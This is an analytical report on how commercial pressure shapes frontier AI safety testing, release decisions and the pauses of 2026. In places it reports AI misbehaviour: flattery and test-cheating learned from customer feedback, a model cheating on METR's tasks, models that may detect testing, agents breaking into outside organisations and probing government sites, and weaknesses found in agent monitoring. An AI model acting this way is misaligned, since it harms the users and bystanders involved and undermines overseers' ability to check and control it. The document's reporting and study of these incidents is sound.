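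Anthropic attacked ChatGPT's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Anthropic doesn't sell ads in Claude, and it gains if customers come to distrust a rival that does. But it also has the underlying incentive, since most of its own revenue depends on use.

The incentive could be stronger if the assistant decides when to start a conversation. In December 2026 OpenAI extended "dots", an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions and can buy things, to all Plus subscribers. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* quotes the analyst Debra Aho Williamson, who wants OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any ads it places there. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from dots to target ads and that it wants to get the assistant right before it considers selling ads in it.

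European regulators may provide an outside check. On 31 August the European Union placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act, which require OpenAI to identify and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being. OpenAI has until around the end of 2026 to comply.

### What goes unreported

Most of what is known about these products comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI explained its April update after users had complained in public, and Cursor described faults it had already fixed. Their accounts are good evidence that training on customers' reactions can produce flattery and cheating in products people use, but not of how often this happens. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and one public failure doesn't mean the other updates were harmless.

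The April fault was unusually easy to spot because it appeared in ordinary conversations. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to only 2 per cent of its simulated users. The same share of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people a week, and the average rating would barely have changed.

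## Documents and testimony on testing time and release decisions

Developers rarely publish how long they tested a model before releasing it. Most of what outsiders know comes from staff who spoke to newspapers, evaluators who noted how long they had access, and the companies' rules and filings.

### The week before GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The launch was the first big chance to apply the company's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking new models for catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush these checks, which took one week. The Post also reported that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

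A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the one-week testing period and called the timing "squeezed", but he considered the week long enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. In April he and the company's leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

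The fallback makes the short test easier to defend. OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not the model, so after a bad result it would have launched a somewhat weaker model on the same date. Testers can object more easily when objecting doesn't cancel the launch. But the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, still had to decide whether a result was alarming, and the team had warned the panel that it would have little time to do so.

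The account of GPT-4o's testing is the best evidence that a launch date has determined how long a frontier developer tested a model, because OpenAI's representative agreed with the critics about the week of testing and didn't want to repeat it. It isn't evidence that OpenAI released a dangerous model, since even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

The article also quotes two former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". William Saunders recalled that safety work was rushed to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February, so he can't have seen GPT-4o's final tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

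### From six months to a few days

Eleven months after that launch, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting less time with OpenAI's new model, o3. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months with GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

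OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

To do as much testing in a week as GPT-4 got in six months, OpenAI would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation can probably speed up a fixed set of questions by that much, but not the work of a biologist who spends an afternoon figuring out how to get a model past its refusals.

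Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. If all of the testing had been 26 times as fast, they would have found them on the third day. If just the routine parts had been faster, a one-week test might have ended before anyone found them.

GPT-4 is an unusual baseline for testing time. The six months before its release in March 2023 began before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI had little revenue to lose by waiting, which fits the commercial explanation. But the model was also well beyond anything testers had seen, so they presumably had to invent many of the tests that they could reuse by 2025.

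The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had skipped some tests. A developer can estimate how much a model could help determined criminals by training it further on dangerous material and then testing it. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. Faster tools can shorten a test but don't explain why a company would skip it. OpenAI responded that no standard requires such tests and that it documents what it does.

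A former employee also raised the problem that testers often get a checkpoint, an unfinished version of a model that the developer goes on changing. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. If so, testing a checkpoint is nearly as good as testing the final model, but outside testers can't easily confirm the similarity before release.

Pressure from a rival was even more explicit in December 2025, when OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so soon after the code red that the model must already have been close to finished. The dates are consistent with OpenAI either cutting its last checks short or moving extra people onto them.

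### How long outside testers get

The most reliable figures come from evaluators who state when they got access. METR got access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release, and to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documents, reports that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

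| Model | Released | Time | What the time refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months | Testing before release | Windows Central |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week | METR's access | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Testers' access | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | One week | Outside evaluators' access | *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |
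| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | One week | Outside evaluators' access | *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |

The big drop in the table comes right after GPT-4, but the rows before and after the drop measure different things. METR's two figures for OpenAI are comparable, and they show that testing time didn't simply fall as revenue rose. METR had access to GPT-5 for four times as long before release as it had to GPT-4.5, in a year when OpenAI's revenue run rate more than tripled. OpenAI may have allowed more time in response to the criticism in April, or because it considered GPT-5 a more important release.

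Testing time may have fallen again since. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so a week of access could allow much less than a week of testing. Building good tests had also become more expensive, because harder tasks use more computing power.

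*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, attempts a systematic count of how long testers had access to models before release. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen corrected it after spot checks, so the entries need checking against the original sources. More seriously, the count can include only models for which somebody disclosed a duration. Developers have more reason to mention a generous period and testers have more reason to complain about a short one, so it is unclear which way the missing models bias the result.

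The European Union's code of practice calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most model evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 roughly meets that standard, but the periods for the two Sonnets fall far short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges that longer access has drawbacks. The extra time may delay the release, the developer has to supervise the access, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test a version customers never get.

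Several groups can test at once, so more testing fits into a short period. A developer's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) describe one release in which the AI Security Institute tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks; METR for autonomy; Pattern Labs for attacks on computer networks; and Apollo Research for deception. The developer paid some private consultants, but says the payment didn't depend on what they found.

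The terms of an evaluator's access matter as well as its length. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, but not for how long. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on private information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI describes the same arrangement as a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

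METR also depends on what the developer tells it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that training hadn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and didn't verify this independently. More weeks of testing wouldn't have settled that question, because answering it requires OpenAI's training records.

### Rules that make room for rivals

Both companies have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and both sets of rules now include competitors' actions as a factor.

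In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

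The clause could plausibly come into play. Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the document that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its V3.2 model in December 2025. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But a more capable model could also be released without published safety tests. Transformer worries that such cases help American companies argue for cutting corners too.

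OpenAI's public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether it happened, while OpenAI judges the others itself. The clause also does nothing about pressure that leaves the rules unchanged, so a company can keep every requirement and still give its testers only a week to meet them.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how Anthropic replaced that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, with published safety goals that it grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to commit to stopping unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer.

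Kaplan's argument is strongest when a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway. If criminals can already get help with an attack from another developer's model, withholding Anthropic's does little to stop them. The argument is much weaker for faults specific to one model. If a version of Claude tends to break into other people's computers during tests, a pause removes that risk whatever OpenAI does. The old promise covered both cases, and Anthropic could have kept it for model-specific faults.

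Tech Trenches compares the timing of the change with Anthropic's valuation. The promise was in place when the company was worth about $4 billion and was still in place at $183 billion. Anthropic dropped it in the month it raised money at $380 billion. The newsletter accepts that this doesn't prove the money caused the change. A company whose value rises almost continuously will make any late change at a high valuation. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation at least as well, since rivals had also become stronger. But the two explanations overlap, because a close rival matters to Anthropic partly because it would take customers.

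Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy does define which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. The policy lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had once promised to include with those definitions. It was reasonable to revise the plan after a year, but Anthropic's promises are less of a constraint if it can change them before they become inconvenient.

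*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays several complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He objected to the dropped commitment, to a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal deployment, and to a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded by citing decisions that he thinks cost the company money, such as applying strict filters to biology questions, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and delaying its Mythos model.

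The remark about second place shows how commercial success can come to look like a safety measure. If a company can protect the world only while it leads, it can justify almost anything that keeps it in the lead, including shorter testing. Amodei seems to accept a weaker version of that premise. His case for Anthropic is that its good practices spread to rivals who compete for the same employees. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also admits that a company can set such an example without being first.

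### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it warned investors in its prospectus that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't take similar ones, Yeni Şafak reports.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe an earlier draft in which Anthropic said that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It also said that safety work is resource-intensive and brings an uncertain return, and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Safety work includes research as well as pre-release testing,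 so this figure doesn't show how much went to testing.

A company that releases a model every month can still test each one for two months by testing two at a time, but it then needs twice as many testers and more chips for them to use. On a schedule like Anthropic's, the number of testers may therefore limit safety testing more than the time between releases does.

Anthropic also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* both connect the warning to Anthropic's use of its own models to build their successors. If AI speeds up development more than it speeds up testing, testers will fall behind even if the company never shortens a test. This would happen even at a company with no rivals, although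 rivals make it harder to pause development while testers catch up.

Release depends on judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and Anthropic told investors that it can't guarantee getting them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also said that some capabilities may be discovered only after customers have the model, which The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* takes as an admission that customers do part of the testing. Every developer of a complicated product could say the same, but the admission matters more for AI because Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophe, as CBS News reports.

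These passages list what could happen, so a warning that testing might fall behind doesn't mean that it has. John Coffee, a securities-law expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, explains that approved disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if a disaster occurs. Anthropic therefore had good reason to mention every risk its lawyers could think of, including ones it considers remote. But a company can't safely invent facts in a prospectus, so its description of how revenue depends on new models deserves more trust than the same words in an advertisement.

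Many reporters were struck by how much danger Anthropic admitted in the document, but thezvi thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. He also noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. That expectation is a stronger commercial reason to hurry than any of the document's statements about customers, because it makes falling behind seem permanent.

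### Insiders and their interests

Staff at both companies became unusually outspoken in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, describes a week in which Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned because he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Another employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

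These statements are about how dangerous AI is, not how long Anthropic tests a model. Coxon came closer to the subject when, according to The State of AI, he told the Journal that safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and Reporter.gr reports that he accused both companies of racing irresponsibly. He can describe the mood at both companies better than an outsider can, but he was at Anthropic for less than a year, and his remarks don't show whether anyone cancelled any tests.

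In the Journal's one concrete example of rivalry changing what researchers do, OpenAI staff set a model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one. No customer had asked for this. The example suggests that a developer can change its schedule in response to a rival's achievements, out of pride and the hope of impressing investors, before any revenue is at stake.

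Almost everyone quoted on testing and slowing down has a stake in the matter. Testers who want more time also want more money and influence for their work, and they don't bear the consequences of a late release. Outside evaluators have a reason to be polite because they need the developer to invite them back. Former employees can speak more freely but may want to justify leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who complained to the press in both 2025 and 2026, now campaigns on AI safety.

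Company leaders can benefit from urging caution as well as from pressing ahead. Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts customers and recruits, so its warnings can be both sincere and good for business. The Journal also quotes sceptics who thought that mounting costs gave Anthropic and OpenAI financial reasons to delay their share sales, whatever they said about safety. Altman called September an ill-advised moment to go public, but OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027. Brad Gerstner insisted that Anthropic would go ahead because the market can price risk, but his firm had just co-led an investment in the company.

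None of these people spoke under oath, so it helps to give more weight to statements they had reason not to make. The OpenAI representative's admission that GPT-4o's testing was compressed is stronger evidence than the same claim from critics, who made it first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also went against his employer's short-term interest when he proposed that leading developers be ready to coordinate a voluntary slowdown. But a coordinated slowdown would hurt OpenAI much less than slowing down alone, so his proposal is weaker evidence of what the company would give up on its own.

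### Whether less time makes testing worse

The complaints about testing time matter only if shorter tests miss more. One reason to think they do is that short tests err by underestimating what a model can do. Evaluators who give up too early conclude that the model can't do something when they just haven't found how to get it to do it.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 in a relatively short time with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group decided the models fell below the "High" threshold in all three areas of risk it tracked. That decision may well have been right, but a short test is least reliable when a model is found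 to be below a threshold, because a hurried tester is more likely to clear a dangerous model than to stop a safe one.

More time doesn't fix every problem with a test. When METR measured the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, it got about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Another month of the same tests would not have settled how to count the cheating. Anthropic told investors that a model may detect when somebody is testing it, and a model that behaves well only under observation can pass a long test as easily as a short one.

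METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should not rely on testing just before release, because they can use the model internally, and someone can steal it, before then. A longer final test would not reduce those risks, so the company would need to test earlier.

Researchers in other fields have measured how hurry affects quality. Since 1992 the FDA, America's drug regulator, has worked to deadlines for reviewing new medicines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five and a half times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible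 range from 1.3 to nearly 28. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no reliable difference in their own analysis. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their conclusion.

If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the danger lies in reviewers having to decide by a fixed date while they still have doubts. The study didn't find that quick reviews are worse than slow ones, and a drug approved just before its deadline had often spent longer under review than one approved early. It is therefore a fair parallel for GPT-4o, whose launch date was set before its tests, but a poor one for a company whose tests finish early because its tools are better.

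The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found clearer evidence among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. A public database records how long each project took and how well the published structure fits the measurements. Proteins that promised more recognition attracted more competition, and scientists finished those projects faster but produced lower-quality structures. The drop in quality was much smaller at publicly funded consortia, whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. This suggests that the main cause was the race to publish, rather than important proteins being harder to study.

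A biologist who hurries risks less than an AI developer does, because a poor protein structure mostly affects other scientists, who can redo the work. Having more to lose from a scandal might make the developer more careful. The larger obstacle to copying Hill and Stein's method is that no database scores the quality of safety tests. Developers could start one by recording, for each model, how long each test took and which serious faults it should have caught but customers found later.

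## The pauses and withheld models of 2026

Several leading developers held back a finished model or stopped a training run in 2026, a year when Anthropic more than tripled its quarterly revenue between winter and autumn. Commercial pressure therefore does not make restraint impossible. It is harder to rule out that companies hold back only after something has gone wrong, or when they lose little by it.

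### Tests that reached outside systems

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, and Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed three break-ins from May.

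The companies gave organisational causes. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet during a test by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic also described its tests as misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, which suggests that nobody had noticed them at the time.

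Monitoring was weak at OpenAI too. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version that ran up to 21 July, according to a note on related reports in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the patches.

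None of these explanations mentions commercial haste. Haste could still have contributed, because engineers with less time to build a test environment make more mistakes, and they would still report the result as a misconfiguration. But the incidents can be explained without haste, because an environment that safely held last year's model may not hold a more capable one. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

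The incidents also complicate the case for longer testing, because the tests themselves harmed organisations that had nothing to do with them. Another month of testing in the same environments would have prolonged the risk to outsiders. The developers needed to improve the environments and monitor the tests more closely before extending them.

### What the companies held back

Several of the pauses affected pretraining or reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of development, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Other pauses affected the release of finished models, or their use in recursive self-improvement, where AI models help to build more capable successors.

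The table draws on PYMNTS, KTVU, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The August details also come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the Google entry from 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

| Date | Step | Reason | Length | What continued |
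|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives a limited group access to Claude Mythos | Danger of misuse | Held back from February to June | Sales of other models |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Sales and other research |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Security and alignment | Several weeks | Sales and other training |
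| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Indefinite | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 September | Google restricts early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Google's other models |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in pretraining its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and other research |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves | Sales of existing models |
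| 30 November | Anthropic announces a wait before each new frontier model can help improve later ones | To slow recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Security, alignment and safety work |

OpenAI paused again in late September after further incidents involving its agents. It stopped other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Google's restriction on Argon is the weakest entry in the table, because a company may limit early access due to a shortage of chips as well as concerns about safety.

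The August steps clearly followed harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had each just disclosed break-ins, and both changed the parts of their work where more break-ins could happen. Mythos doesn't fit that pattern, since Anthropic held it back months before any of the four companies had disclosed an incident.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of internal checks stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. It acted on its researchers' concerns about Astra, but after a summer of public incidents it also had much more to lose from another one.

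Amodei says Anthropic's November delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard, and that there had been no security incident or credible concern about one (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations a few months earlier, so it is fair to call the delay "proactive" only in a narrow sense.

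### What holding back cost

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos has the best-documented downside. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that holding it back had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's accounts show no obvious damage. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while most customers couldn't use Mythos. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but the company was already short of chips.

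The Decoder says Anthropic was using a PR tactic when it described Mythos as "too dangerous" to release, and that OpenAI had already done the same with its early model GPT-2. The label certainly brought publicity, but months of a lead are a lot to give up for it. The same article also reports that METR could barely measure what Mythos could do, so the model probably was unusual.

The benefit of the delay may also have been short-lived. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, at first expected attackers to need about six months to get comparable abilities, then concluded they would need much less. If so, each month that Anthropic held Mythos back was a large share of the time defenders had before attackers caught up.

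OpenAI's August pause probably cost it little in sales. It announced the pause on 18 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then, on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 cost it whatever customers would have paid for the improvement over GPT-6, an amount nobody outside OpenAI knows. But OpenAI could wait more easily with a flagship less than a month old than it could have with an outdated one.

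Other companies kept releasing models. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September alone, according to a count by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV. NDTV adds at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from American developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news about GPT-6.1. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

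So the restraint didn't visibly spread, but some companies happened to slow down at the same time. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. He also suspects that Chinese developers had become less of a threat because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic chose a good time to wait, because a firm that delays loses much less when its closest rival is delayed too.

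### How a withheld model still pays

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside evidence of how much a developer gains from using a model it isn't selling in its own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models.

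They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

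METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of work produces an extra 0.9 years of progress. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, it adds what would have taken nearly nine months at the old pace.

Much of this help came from models that customers couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and are hard to reconcile with progress that only doubled. Either people greatly overestimate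 how much AI helps them, or something such as compute for experiments limits how much their extra output speeds up research.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend is clear only when the internal models are included.

A developer loses less by withholding a model if it can still use the model internally. Withholding prevents customers from misusing the model, but the developer's own agents can still cause harm, as they did in the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for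 automated research.

Anthropic's delays seem to have affected internal use as well. Scripps News reports that Amodei said setbacks in launching models both internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". One would expect this if internal models are as valuable as METR's findings suggest.

Anyone relying on the report has to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible and both favour redaction, so we can't tell from the redactions which mattered more to Anthropic.

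Another omission matters more for judging commercial pressure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The check would have been the first by an outside group of how much a frontier developer spends on safety as its revenue grows.

### What the share price can and can't show

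If investors punished restraint, a company with shareholders would have a strong reason to avoid it. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI. Investors may have liked the delay, or at least not minded it, but the rise alone doesn't establish that.

The day's price is a poor test of either idea because the delay wasn't news. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The essay added the dates, the 14-day wait and the pause in general releases.

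An index change also moved the price that day. MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its widely used share indexes at the close of trading, and funds that copy an index have to buy whatever joins it. Anthropic had sold only a small part of the company to the public, and forced buying moves a price more when few shares are available. The shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later, as the close approached. Some of the rise may also have been a recovery, since Scripps News links to a report of a sell-off in AI shares.

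Even without these complications, the cost of a six-week delay would be too small to detect in a 16 per cent move in shares that had been trading for eleven days. At the run rate of $81 billion that Anthropic reported for October, six weeks of revenue comes to about $9 billion, well under 1 per cent of the $1.3 trillion at which Scripps News values the company. Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because its existing models remain on sale. A permanent loss of customers to a rival would cost far more, but investors would need months to see it.

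The share sale is better evidence. Two months after its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic raised a record $81 billion from investors who could read about the delay in the prospectus. So a company can announce this much restraint and still raise that much money. But METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace came out two weeks before the shares began trading, and investors may have bought them because of that speed.

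### Six weeks, or two to three days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to make the right ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks.

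Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a very different estimate. In his group's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff and existing models can go on finding better algorithms, which the delayed run can then use.

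Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they measure different things. Releasing a model six weeks late can lose a company six weeks of sales while hardly slowing research towards the next model. The delay would then be a real commercial sacrifice but would do little to slow the most dangerous developments.

Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the new model's weights, though, rather than to slow research. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Improvements like these are worth having before the weights exist, even if they delay very little.

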